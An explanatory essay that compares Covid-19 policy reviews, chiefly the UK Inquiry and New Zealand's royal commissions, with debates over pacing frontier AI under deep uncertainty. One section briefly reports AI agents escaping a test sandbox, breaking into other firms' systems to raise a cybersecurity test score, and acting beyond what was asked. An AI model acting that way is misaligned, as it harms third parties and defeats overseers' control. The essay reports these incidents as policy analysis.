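# Lessons from Covid-19 policy reviews for governing AI under deep uncertainty

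## The pandemic reviews and the AI policy debate

When Covid-19 spread in early 2020, governments had to choose between very costly policies before anyone understood the disease. Public inquiries, legislators and academics have since examined when ministers acted, whether restrictions worked, what they cost, how officials explained them, and how they affected trust and the law. Governments and AI companies now face a similar choice. Many of the people who build the most advanced AI systems think those systems could do great harm but disagree about how and when, and slowing down would be expensive. The pandemic left an unusually large written record of governments acting in ignorance, which makes it a natural place to look for lessons, as long as readers consider who wrote the record and what they were allowed to examine.

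### Deep uncertainty

A casino owner does not know where the roulette ball will land but knows the odds, and so can price every bet. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight called this risk and distinguished it from uncertainty, which *AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström, 2021) describes as cases where the probabilities are unknown or do not exist.

The DMDU Society, an association of specialists in decision-making under deep uncertainty, uses the term "deep uncertainty" where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. The research organisation RAND lists the same three elements in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* and joins them with "and/or", so ignorance or disagreement about any one of them is enough. If the odds were known and the values agreed, a minister could calculate the expected harm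 of each option and pick the smallest, but under deep uncertainty there is no agreed calculation to make. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel quote an earlier analyst, Quade, who ranked ordinary chance variation "among the least of our worries" compared with this sort of ignorance.

Early 2020 had all three elements, although some facts arrived quickly. Chinese scientists sequenced the virus on 3 January and released the genome on 10 January, which let laboratories elsewhere start designing tests. *Chapter 1* of the UK's official technical report on the pandemic lists the questions that remained open: how severe the disease was, how it spread, how long people stayed infectious, and whether people without symptoms could keep the epidemic growing. Scientists filled the gaps with what they knew about related viruses, especially the SARS virus, whose genome is about 80 per cent similar. The comparison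 helped with drugs and vaccines, but it was misleading about transmission, which mattered a great deal for policy. People with the new virus could pass it on before they felt ill, and some never felt ill at all, so isolating the sick was a much weaker measure. More accurate probabilities would not have corrected this mistake, because the underlying model of how the disease worked was wrong.

Covid-19's fatality rate was hard to estimate because nobody knew how many people had been infected. Suppose a city counts 50 deaths among 1,000 confirmed cases, a rate of 5 per cent. If testing has missed nine in every ten infections, the true number of infections is 10,000 and the fatality rate is 0.5 per cent. Britain was poorly equipped to estimate total infections. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* reported that laboratories lacked coordinated capacity and that widespread community testing had stopped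 by March 2020. By 13 March it was clear that true case numbers were several times higher than the earlier estimate, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*.

It was also unclear whether people would stay at home if the government merely asked, and how long they would obey an order. Until mid-March the British plan was to use measures short of a lockdown to produce a manageable wave over the summer. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, later said that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply measures so precisely, according to the BBC.

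Policymakers also faced uncertainty about values, such as how much lost schooling or income it is right to accept to prevent one death. No discovery about the virus could answer that question. Nordström, following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, points out that more information may resolve uncertainty about facts but not other kinds of uncertainty. This is one reason the argument about Covid policy has continued after the emergency ended.

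### The pandemic in outline

The first official reports of an unexplained pneumonia came from Wuhan, China, at the end of December 2019. By early April 2020, half the world's population, 3.9 billion people, were living under quarantine (Macedo and Lee, *In Covid's Wake*, 2025). Many countries relaxed their rules that summer and met a second wave in the autumn. Vaccination began in the UK in December 2020, as a more transmissible variant, Alpha, was spreading there. Delta followed in 2021 and Omicron that winter. Omicron was less severe, but so many people caught it that more than 30,000 died with Covid-19 in the UK between November 2021 and June 2022. The World Health Organization has counted more than 7 million confirmed deaths worldwide (Princeton SPIA, 2025). New Zealand, which at first tried to eliminate the virus behind closed borders, attributes about 5,500 deaths to it.

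Before vaccines, governments relied on non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), which are measures against an epidemic other than drugs or vaccines, such as masks, school closures and limits on gatherings. The most severe NPI is a lockdown, a legally binding order to stay at home or to close most workplaces and gatherings. Voluntary advice does not count as a lockdown. The UK government issued advice on 16 March 2020 and imposed a lockdown on 23 March, so a study's answer about what worked can depend on which date it treats as the start of the policy. Once vaccines existed, many governments added mandates, which made vaccination a condition of work or entry. Throughout the pandemic, governments also used border controls, testing and contact tracing, and ran very large programmes to support wages and businesses.

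### Who reviewed the response, and with what powers

There are many reviews of the pandemic response. New Zealand's government counted 75 within its own administration, with 1,639 recommendations, before its royal commission had heard any evidence. The debate relies mostly on six larger reviews.

The largest of these reviews is the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, a former Court of Appeal judge. She can compel documents and take evidence on oath, but the *Inquiries Act 2005* bars her from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability. Boris Johnson, whose decisions as prime minister she was to examine, set the remit after a public consultation that drew over 20,000 responses. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Terms of Reference* (2022) cover preparation and response in all four UK nations up to 28 June 2022. They also direct the Inquiry to identify lessons for other civil emergencies,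 which gives people outside public health some justification for using its findings.

Hallett divided the UK Covid-19 Inquiry into modules. According to the Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page, the Module 1 report, on preparedness, came out in July 2024 and the Module 2 report, on the central political decisions, in November 2025. Reports on healthcare systems, vaccines and treatments, and procurement followed between March and July 2026. The *Care Sector (Module 6) Report* (2026) appeared in October and the *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) in November. Three more reports, on children and young people, the economic response and the impact on society, are due in the first half of 2027, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *January newsletter* (2026). The Inquiry has therefore judged when ministers should have acted before publishing its main reports on the harm their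 actions caused.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a smaller review, the COVID-19 Response Inquiry, in September 2023. Its three-member panel, led by Robyn Kruk, a former senior official, reported in October 2024. The panel lacked a royal commission's power to compel witnesses, and its terms excluded decisions that state and territory governments made on their own. This was a serious gap because the states ordered most lockdowns and school closures. The panel still concluded in its summary that many of the measures "are unlikely to be accepted by the population again".

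*The Lancet*, a medical journal, convened an international commission that reported in September 2022, before the British hearings began. The commission could compare countries but had no power to demand evidence from them. In the United States, the House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic published its final report in December 2024. The subcommittee could issue subpoenas, but its Republican majority chose the questions, and the Democratic members published their own conclusions.

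*In Covid's Wake* is an unofficial review by Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton University, who worked from the public record. This meant they lacked access to private papers and sworn testimony, but it left them free to examine institutions other than governments. Much of their criticism is of journalism, science and the universities.

### New Zealand's two phases

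New Zealand came close to testing whether the sponsor of a review decides what it finds. In December 2022, Jacinda Ardern's Labour government, which had managed the pandemic, set up a royal commission chaired by Tony Blakely, an epidemiologist. New Zealand Legislation's *Royal Commission of Inquiry (COVID-19 Lessons) Order 2022* (2022), which set the commission's terms, stated that the country's measures "generally enjoyed high levels of public support". It excluded vaccine efficacy and how officials had applied the rules in individual cases. The commission heard people in private. Its November 2024 report ran to 713 pages and made 39 recommendations, according to RNZ's *Government releases first Royal Commission Covid-19 report* (2024).

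By then a new coalition was in office, and it had promised a wider inquiry. 1News (2024) quoted one critic who called the first phase "compromised" by Blakely's part in planning the response. The internal affairs minister, Brooke van Velden, objected that the government under investigation had written the terms. Phase Two got new terms and two new commissioners, who could hold public hearings. They had to judge whether decisions on vaccines, mandates, lockdowns and testing had struck "a reasonable balance" between public health and social and economic disruption. Except on vaccines, they could consider only decisions from February 2021 to October 2022, which excluded 2020, when New Zealand's strategy worked best.

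*Whītiki Aotearoa*, published by NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned in March 2026, was much less harsh than one might have expected. The commissioners concluded that the country "did well" and that its decisions were on the whole "considered and appropriate". They largely agreed with Phase One that some mandates were too broad and lasted too long. The new remit affected what they focused on. The Spinoff's *Covid-19 inquiry makes final findings on spending, mandates and lockdowns* describes long passages on inflation, central bank policy, and workers who lost their jobs under mandates and never returned to their professions.

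The terms of reference therefore changed the subject matter considerably but the overall verdict only slightly. This counts against the cynical view that whoever pays for a review dictates the answer, although it is evidence from one country and the two phases were not independent. Grant Illingworth, who chaired the second, had also sat on the first, and the terms required his team to consider the earlier report. The divergence came from the politicians. RNZ (2026) reported that Simeon Brown, the health minister, stressed findings that his predecessors had passed over options to end restrictions earlier, while the Labour leader, Chris Hipkins, took the same document as confirmation that the response had been robust.

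### Too late, too much, or too slow to learn

The disagreement is wider across countries. In the UK Inquiry, Hallett described the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late".

Macedo and Lee think governments did too much. According to the Harvard Gazette's *What we still need to learn from pandemic* (2025), which summarises their book, they find no evidence that NPIs reduced mortality and conclude that the measures did significant damage. They argue that governments copied Wuhan's lockdown and dropped their existing pandemic plans. In their view, people who could work from a laptop benefited, "essential" workers remained exposed, and long school closures hurt the poorest families most.

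A third complaint is that governments were too slow to learn. New Zealand's Phase Two commissioners found that the country did not adapt its strategy to later variants early enough. Phase One had offered a reason, that everyone was "on the dance floor" and nobody was standing back to watch. In the UK, none of the four governments entered the first lockdown with a plan for leaving it, and all four failed to recognise the threat from Alpha, which the Inquiry considers entirely foreseeable. They had improved by the time of Delta, when they delayed reopening while vaccination caught up.

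The criticisms that governments acted "too late" and did "too much" conflict over what would have happened under different decisions, which researchers can estimate but never observe. The UK Inquiry says that without the March 2020 lockdown the loss of life would have been unacceptable, while Macedo and Lee doubt that such measures saved lives. They disagree a little less than this suggests, since the Inquiry also believes that earlier, milder restrictions might have made that lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Slowness to learn is compatible with either view, since a government can introduce a measure late and then keep it too long. The New Zealand commissioners found this pattern in the vaccine mandate for border workers, which they thought should have started and ended sooner.

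### The decisions facing governments and AI companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their sealed test environment, gone online and broken into the systems of at least two other companies. The agents had been trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused its model training in response, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

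A week later, employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). An early copy had 1,171 names, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research itself, and the signatories argue that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They concede that it is hard to predict how much faster progress would be.

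The letter's signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026) stresses in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for use if slowing ever becomes necessary. The signatories turn to government because each company would lose ground to competitors by slowing alone, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma.

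The immediate decision for governments is whether to build the means of slowing AI before there is agreement that anyone should use them. The letter leaves open what evidence would justify a slowdown, who could order or end one, and which other countries would have to take part. By November Amodei had gone beyond the letter and outlined legislation for frontier developers. Companies can also act in the meantime. Several already publish a frontier safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that developers should voluntarily start designing coordination mechanisms without waiting for the US government.

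The debate over automated research seems to meet the full definition of deep uncertainty. The parties have no agreed model of how automated research would speed up progress and no track record from which to estimate probabilities, and they weigh the benefits of faster progress differently. Nordström argued in 2021 that AI policy already involved deep uncertainty, although she was writing about the use of narrow AI systems in public services. The uncertainty about automated research is, if anything, greater.

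In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues for preparing early because, without groundwork, governments and companies will either fail to coordinate or do so "via much worse mechanisms". Macedo and Lee object partly that governments in 2020 discarded plans they had made in calmer times and improvised something more drastic. On that point they are closer to the letter's signatories than the "too much" label suggests, although someone persuaded by them might reply that a government equipped for an emergency will be quick to declare one.

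## How an AI emergency resembles a pandemic and how it differs

People already use Covid-19 to argue for opposite AI policies. In February, the AI entrepreneur Shumer (2026) told readers of *Something big is happening in AI* that they were living through another February 2020, the early phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid". In September, the political writer Lind (2026) used the comparison in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* to warn against rushed regulation, and argued that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the threats from AI.

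A pandemic lesson is useful for AI only if the reason it held in the pandemic also holds for AI. "Act before you are certain" held because harm compounded while ministers waited, so it carries over to AI threats that compound. "Protect public trust" held partly because millions of people needed to change their behaviour, and a rule for five companies requires much less public behaviour change. Where nobody knows whether the reason for a lesson holds for AI, the lesson is only a hypothesis.

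*Managing pandemics as super wicked problems* (Auld, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) compared Covid-19 with climate change on four features of the climate problem: time is running out, no central authority is in charge, the people who want to solve the problem also cause it, and governments discount the future irrationally. Covid-19 had all four, so the advice to set durable goals carried over. But time ran out much faster in the pandemic, over hours and days, when officials knew least about the disease. Because of this difference in degree, pandemic policy needed rules that officials could change within days, whereas climate policy can benefit from rules that are hard to undo.

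### What they have in common

If infections double every three days and a government takes two weeks to agree on a response, it will face about 25 times as many infections as when it started. People who worry about automated AI research fear something similar, because each system could help build a more capable successor. In late September 2026, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents had done things nobody asked for, while governments were mostly "debating, drafting and waiting". But measures of AI capability track harm less directly than infection counts do. Capability could double without hurting anyone, or a small gain could make a serious attack possible for the first time.

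Decisive evidence may also arrive after the harm. Auld and colleagues point out that officials facing a new disease must start from a best guess about how it spreads. AI policymakers may have even less to go on, since many of the most worrying risks come from systems that do not exist yet. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that nuclear safety and similar fields learned to coordinate through practice and past failures, which is a poor option if AI failures become more severe and leave less time to respond.

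People can disagree about whether a warning was right even after the event. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists a 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions of people as a failed prophecy, comparing it with 7 million Covid deaths over three years. But estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths that nobody recorded as Covid, run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million, so the forecast was about right on that measure.

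Protective measures burden people who see no benefit from them. In 2020, a young waiter could lose a job to protect strangers, and if the policy worked, there was no visible disaster to justify the sacrifice. In AI, Mengesha argues, the benefits of caution spread across everyone while the burden falls on the company that slows down. Uncertainty makes this prisoner's dilemma worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avert a climate catastrophe. When players do not know the threshold for catastrophe, contributions collapse, even among people who would prefer that everyone paid.

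Experts disagree in public about both hazards. In September 2026, Dario Amodei described five cases in which researchers had used Anthropic's AI for work on viruses that he considered dangerous. The medical historian Honigsbaum reports in *Regulate or die!* (2026) that the virologist Kristian Andersen replied that many of the examples were "just basic research". Another virologist, Angela Rasmussen, accused AI companies of invoking imaginary bioweapons to distract from the safety of their own products. An outsider cannot easily tell how much of such a dispute is about facts and how much is about values. Auld and colleagues attribute the Oxford epidemiologist Sunetra Gupta's opposition to strict quarantines to her concern about inequality. They also note that she contradicted most of the prevailing models, so her disagreement was probably not only about values.

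### Where they differ

Once Covid-19 had spread, any well-equipped laboratory could take a swab and study the virus, whereas most frontier AI models sit on their developers' servers. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, found in March that regulators largely relied on what developers reported or on access developers granted voluntarily. Developers have commercial reasons not to disclose what their systems can do and security reasons not to disclose the systems' weaknesses. Applying pandemic lessons about collecting and sharing data to AI therefore also requires getting the data out of the companies.

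This concentration also gives governments an advantage they lacked against the virus, since they can order a company to stop training a model. The advantage is smaller for open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, because nobody can recall them once developers publish them.

People may have created the pandemic hazard, as they create the AI one. In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (2026), the economist Tabarrok points out that if Covid-19 began with a laboratory leak, which is plausible but unproven, a research accident has already killed millions. In Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* (2024), the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil observed that regulation confines dangerous biological research to verified facilities, while the most powerful AI comes from companies with a "move fast and break things" culture. The difference is real, but the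 possibility of a leak complicates it, and the regulation of biological research was less settled than the contrast implies. The US government was still tightening its rules on dangerous experiments with pandemic pathogens in July 2026.

Wasil's other differences are more convincing. Scientists understand pathogens much better than frontier AI systems, which are "black boxes" even to AI researchers. AI threats are also more varied. Pathogens differ from one another, but they all infect living things. Wasil's list of AI threats includes terrorists misusing a model, a system escaping human control, and a foreign adversary deploying AI without safeguards. One incident may also fall into several categories, as in Mengesha's example of a cyberattack that compromises the safety procedures of biological laboratories.

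Lind sees this variety as a reason to regulate by sector, because there is "no 'one' AI" to regulate. That is sensible for medical software or lending decisions, but it helps less with a general-purpose system that escapes its developer's control, because no sector is obviously responsible for it. When Wasil wrote, it was unclear which US agency, if any, was supposed to examine such threats. The variety also makes it risky to plan in detail for a single scenario. Even SARS, a close relative of Covid-19, was a misleading guide to how Covid-19 spread.

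One kind of AI emergency would itself be a pandemic. Tabarrok argues that AI raises this risk by tutoring a researcher through each practical problem in the lab, which a manual cannot do. If a pathogen made with AI's help escaped, the lessons from Covid-19 about testing, vaccines and restrictions would apply directly.

AI also brings large benefits. *Something big is happening in AI* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026), a reply to Shumer, objects that AI is not an epidemic to "hunker down and wait out". Its examples include a hospital that uses AI to find the most urgent patient messages and a device that helps stroke survivors speak again. The virus offered nothing comparable. But governments in 2020 could not restrict the virus, so they restricted work, school and social contact, which people valued highly. Limits on AI resemble a lockdown in that both give up something good to avoid a danger that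 comes with it.

Rivalry between states is a bigger difference. Countries competed for masks and vaccines, but none stood to gain from a more infectious virus, whereas the United States and China both see AI as a source of strategic advantage. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. In 2020 a country could protect its people for a while by closing its borders, as New Zealand did, but a country that acts alone to slow its AI companies may still face danger from systems built elsewhere.

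Lockdowns applied to everyone, whereas most proposed rules for frontier AI apply to firms, so findings about loneliness, lost schooling and public fatigue apply poorly to AI. Lobbying matters more than it did in the pandemic. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a report that the digital industry's lobbying spending in Brussels rose by more than 50 per cent in four years, to $175 million in 2025. This difference between lockdowns and AI rules would shrink if a government shut off a system that hospitals and employers relied on, because ordinary people would feel the restriction almost at once.

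Finally, the emergency phase of a pandemic ends. If each infected person would infect three others in a population with no immunity, the epidemic stops growing once two-thirds of people are immune, because each case then produces only one more on average. In his op-ed *AI Is Not Covid*, the technology broadcaster John Coogan argues against Shumer that infections must level off because there are only so many people to infect, while AI has no such ceiling in sight. Coogan also expects bottlenecks to spread out AI's social effects and give people time to adjust. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a forum post written after the worst of the pandemic, adds that Covid was "essentially pure threat" and still proved impossible to eradicate. A useful technology would be even harder to remove. In 2020, governments could tell people that restrictions would last until vaccines arrived. AI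 policy has no equivalent endpoint, so anyone proposing emergency restrictions has to say what would end them.

### Whether extra time would help

If AI develops gradually, institutions might have years to notice problems and respond. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna asked whether they would use that time. She used fellow researcher Paul Christiano's definition of "slow takeoff", in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, doubling takes more than 23 years.

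Krakovna argued that a slow takeoff lets institutions learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that there is a serious problem. The pandemic offered the same advantages, and most governments wasted them. They had experience of SARS but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to stock protective equipment or expand testing. In March 2020 many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu, and those who wanted early action looked panicked rather than prudent. She concluded that, without better institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. Roger Bate, in the Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, draws nearly the opposite policy conclusion, that the pandemic gives little reason to trust regulators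 with AI.

A commenter on Krakovna's post argued that governments took about two months to act on Covid, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if they had several years to respond to AI. The commenter also thought the underlying causes of dangerous AI behaviour would already be visible in weaker systems, whereas the pandemic had produced new problems such as broken supply chains. Others replied that governments had also failed at familiar problems, and the commenter conceded this.

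The reader's better point was that governments in 2020 were trying to limit a virus that already existed, while the aim of AI safety is to stop dangerous systems from being built or deployed. A fair comparison would therefore be with how well governments prevented pandemics before 2020. Krakovna replied that they could have done more, for instance by improving laboratory safety and reducing contact with wild animals that carry viruses.

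Another reader thought Covid resembled a fast takeoff because it appeared suddenly, while gradual AI progress would be obvious to everyone. Krakovna partly agreed, and suggested that the rushed response of 2020 was most relevant to an AI transition lasting months, while the world's poor readiness before 2020 was most relevant to one lasting years. This seems the most useful reading of her comparison, and it makes the years before the pandemic more instructive for AI than much of the debate about lockdowns. It also seems less safe to count on having several years to decide than it did in 2020, since six years have passed and leading developers believe automated AI research may be close.

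When Krakovna later revisited the post, she still broadly endorsed it. She added that Britain delayed locking down against Alpha, which she attributed to a reluctance to cancel Christmas, and that countries imposed travel bans after Omicron was already spreading inside their borders. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. Institutions may improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an earlier one. That condition is hard to meet for AI because the possible threats are so varied.

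### Which crises leave lasting rules behind

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on binding international AI rules until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They therefore examined what earlier crises produced and identified four factors that determine whether a crisis leads to lasting governance.

The response to a crisis depends first on whether people see an isolated failure or a shared threat that justifies exceptional measures. Crises also concentrate authority, which speeds up decisions if others accept that authority as legitimate and fragments the response if they do not. Decisions then need existing pathways, such as laws, international forums or emergency procedures, because crises rarely create new ones. Reforms last only if enough powerful parties have an incentive to keep them after the emergency.

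The study applies these ideas to three cases.

| Crisis | Harm and its cause | Institutions available | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Hit all major economies at once; specialists understood how it spread | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | New bank capital rules and a global Financial Stability Board |
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | Infected over 200,000 computers in 100 countries in a day through a known software flaw | A new British cyber security centre, but no international body with jurisdiction | Reforms in Britain, little internationally |
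| Covid-19 | Hit every region; governments disputed its origin and whom to blame | A World Health Organization without enforcement powers | Little binding international machinery |

Chatham House classes Covid-19 as a failure of international governance because the pandemic had the scale and urgency to force cooperation but produced little durable governance. Politicised expertise and arguments over the virus's origin prevented a shared view of the threat. The WHO was already weak, and governments put their own vaccine supplies first. Even the later Pandemic Agreement left important matters, including fair vaccine access and preparedness funding, non-binding or without guidance. This judgement concerns international governance, so it is compatible with a finding that a particular country handled the pandemic well.

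Three cases cannot show which factor mattered most. The study suggests that crises are less likely to produce new rules when people can blame specific actors. Yet the financial crisis produced new rules even though it began in the American mortgage market and many people blamed the banks. This may be because specialists agreed on how the damage had spread. Lasting rules are not necessarily good ones, and the study acknowledges that poorer countries had little say in the financial reforms after 2008.

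The AI debate looks more like Covid-19 than the financial crisis because experts dispute the danger, the two leading powers want an advantage over each other, and no international body can enforce a decision. Chatham House expects countries to coordinate more easily on narrower crises in sectors with respected technical experts. An AI failure that froze payments across several large economies might therefore produce international rules sooner than a more dangerous loss of control whose cause nobody could agree on.

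## Warning signs, preparation and the cost of delay

British scientists heard about a strange pneumonia in China in the first days of January 2020, and Boris Johnson announced a lockdown on 23 March. The government had nearly twelve weeks of warnings in between, and its scientific advisers were at work for most of that time. It is hard to explain why their work led to so little action before March.

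### From first alarm to lockdown

On 2 January, ProMED, a service that alerts health workers to emerging diseases, reported that the World Health Organization was in touch with Beijing about the outbreak, according to BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had become alarmed by about 8 January and put his worries in an email on 21 January (*Module 2 Day 10 Transcript*, 2023). The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gives ministers scientific advice in a crisis, first met about the virus on 22 January (*Precautionary SAGE 1 minutes*, 2020).

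SAGE then met nine times between 3 and 27 February, according to the official list in *SAGE meetings, February 2020* (2024). Politicians moved more slowly. Johnson did not chair a meeting of COBR, the committee in which ministers manage national emergencies, until 2 March. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, reported the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's finding that neither COBR nor the cabinet met during the February half-term holiday. Baroness Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" in her statement on the Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*.

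All four UK governments knew that in the "reasonable worst case", a standard planning scenario, up to 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus. That is nearly 54 million infections in a country of about 67 million people. But an official can accept a worst case as a planning assumption without believing that it will happen, and a minister cannot decide what to do next week from that number alone.

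Hallett blames Johnson's optimism that the virus "would amount to nothing", his attention to other priorities, and misleading assurances from the health department about the country's readiness. The devolved governments relied too much on London to take the lead. In Scotland, the government's Chief Scientist for health, David Crossman, played no part in the response until March. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, reports that Crossman doubted he would "have had much traction" had he spoken up more.

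Scientific consensus could also delay action. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told a parliamentary inquiry that as early as 28 January he found it hard to push for widespread testing of people without symptoms because his scientific advisers were against it. According to Medical Xpress (2021), both he and Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings said they had been reluctant to challenge the scientists. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, responded that governments should stop claiming to follow the science and instead deliberate about what to do "when the problem is urgent but certainty eludes us".

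Some scientists doubted that their advice was reaching the top of government. On 10 March, Neil Ferguson, who led the epidemic modelling at Imperial College London, emailed a Downing Street adviser a paper on when to introduce restrictions and what should trigger them, and was very keen for Johnson to see it. Evidence at a UK Covid-19 Inquiry hearing (2023) indicated that he would not have sent it if he had been satisfied with how his views were getting through. Within days, the government replaced the committees through which SAGE's advice had reached ministers. Vallance later said it became "less clear" how scientific advice fed into the new ones. Hallett recommends a fixed reporting line from the start of any future emergency.

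In the section of her report headed "Lost time", Hallett grants that overreaction was also a danger, but does not accept uncertainty as an excuse after mid-February. By then there was more evidence than in January. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, point out that Chinese hospitals had begun publishing data on which patients were most at risk. In one of these early studies, 41 per cent of a group of Wuhan cases were suspected of having caught the virus in hospital. Although this warning had an obvious practical use, the British models left out infection within hospitals. In Scotland, the share of serious Covid cases that began in hospital later peaked at around 60 per cent.

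An inquiry into a disaster still has an unfair advantage over the government it judges, because it knows the warning proved right. Governments also hear warnings about diseases that fade away, and swine flu in 2009 was milder than many feared. A minister who closed schools after every warning like those of January 2020 would do a lot of damage. This justifies delaying lockdowns much more than it justifies delaying cheap preparations such as expanding testing, which would have been worth doing that February even if the virus was probably going to fade.

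### What one week costs

If infections double every *d* days, waiting *t* days multiplies them by 2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of three days, a week's delay multiplies infections by 2^(7/3), or about five. If infections fall at the same rate whenever lockdown begins, the delay also makes the total number of infections and deaths about five times larger. Acting a week earlier would therefore prevent about 80 per cent of those deaths.

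The Inquiry's own estimate is much lower. It cites modelling in which a lockdown on 16 March, a week before the real one, would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 by 1 July. The BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* gives this as 48 per cent of deaths in the first wave, which implies a total of about 48,000. The simple formula's answer for the same week varies widely with the doubling time.

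| Doubling time | Growth in infections over one week | Deaths prevented by acting a week earlier | Out of 48,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 80% | 38,000 |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 62% | 30,000 |
| 7 days | 2.0 times | 50% | 24,000 |
| 14 days | 1.4 times | 29% | 14,000 |

The modelled figure matches a doubling time of about seven and a half days, much longer than the three days often used to illustrate the danger of delay. The main reason is probably that people were already taking precautions that week. The government advised people on 16 March to keep their distance and to isolate with their households if anyone fell ill, and many had already changed their habits. The model therefore compares a week of lockdown with a week of voluntary caution. Some transmission also took place in hospitals and care homes, where an order to stay at home has less effect, so deaths from those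 infections would have fallen proportionally less.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, researchers and long-standing critics of the pandemic response, object that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* notes that the estimate came from Ferguson's team at Imperial. The source matters because Ferguson had argued for early restrictions at the time, but that does not make the estimate wrong. The better complaint is that the Inquiry said an earlier lockdown "would have resulted in" the lower death toll, when the figure depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved if lockdown had started a week earlier.

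An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) goes further, calling the idea that one extra week could almost halve deaths "simply not credible". It cites a review of many studies that found lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3 per cent on average. If that average applied to England in March 2020, the Inquiry's figure could not be right. But even if the review is reliable, its average includes lockdowns that began after people had already withdrawn from public life, and it is a poor guide to one particular week of fast growth.

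### Whether infections had already peaked

Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, and his colleagues object that new infections in England were probably falling before the lockdown began.

The usual argument for lockdowns is that cases and deaths kept rising until governments ordered people to stay at home, and then fell. Wood and colleagues reply that this pattern would have appeared whether or not lockdowns caused the fall, because no government would impose such a drastic measure while deaths were falling, a lockdown was always the last measure tried, and every wave ends eventually. Deaths also lag behind infections by weeks, so rising deaths on 23 March are weak evidence of whether the advice of 16 March was working.

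To find out when people had caught the virus, they worked backwards from deaths. The expected number of deaths on any day is a sum over everyone infected earlier, with each day's fatal infections multiplied by the chance that the disease takes exactly that long to kill:

deaths on day *t* = Σ (fatal infections on day *t* − *d*) × (probability that death takes *d* days)

Statisticians know the number of deaths each day from hospital records and can estimate from patients' histories how long fatal infections last, so they can work out how many people were infected each day. In the distribution that Wood's team used, the median time from infection to death was about 23 days. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) note in their slides that deaths had peaked by 10 April. Counting back 23 days gives 18 March. This is only a rough check, because some patients die much sooner than others, but it shows why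 they doubt that infections were still rising on 23 March.

Two other sources broadly agree with the reconstruction from deaths. The REACT-2 survey tested a random sample of people in England for antibodies and asked those who tested positive when their symptoms had started. Random testing by the Office for National Statistics covers the later waves. Both sources place the peaks slightly earlier than the reconstruction does, and before each lockdown.

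The method assumes that infections follow a smooth curve, and a smooth curve fitted to a sudden drop starts to bend before the drop occurs. A lockdown that stopped growth overnight might therefore look as if it came after the peak. Wood's team reduced this problem by smoothing the logarithm of infections, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line, though a sudden change of direction still leaves a corner that a smooth curve can't follow exactly. REACT-2 avoids this problem but relies on people's memories. Some people had probably mistaken an ordinary cold in February for Covid. The team replies that there were too few of these cases to account for the fall before lockdown.

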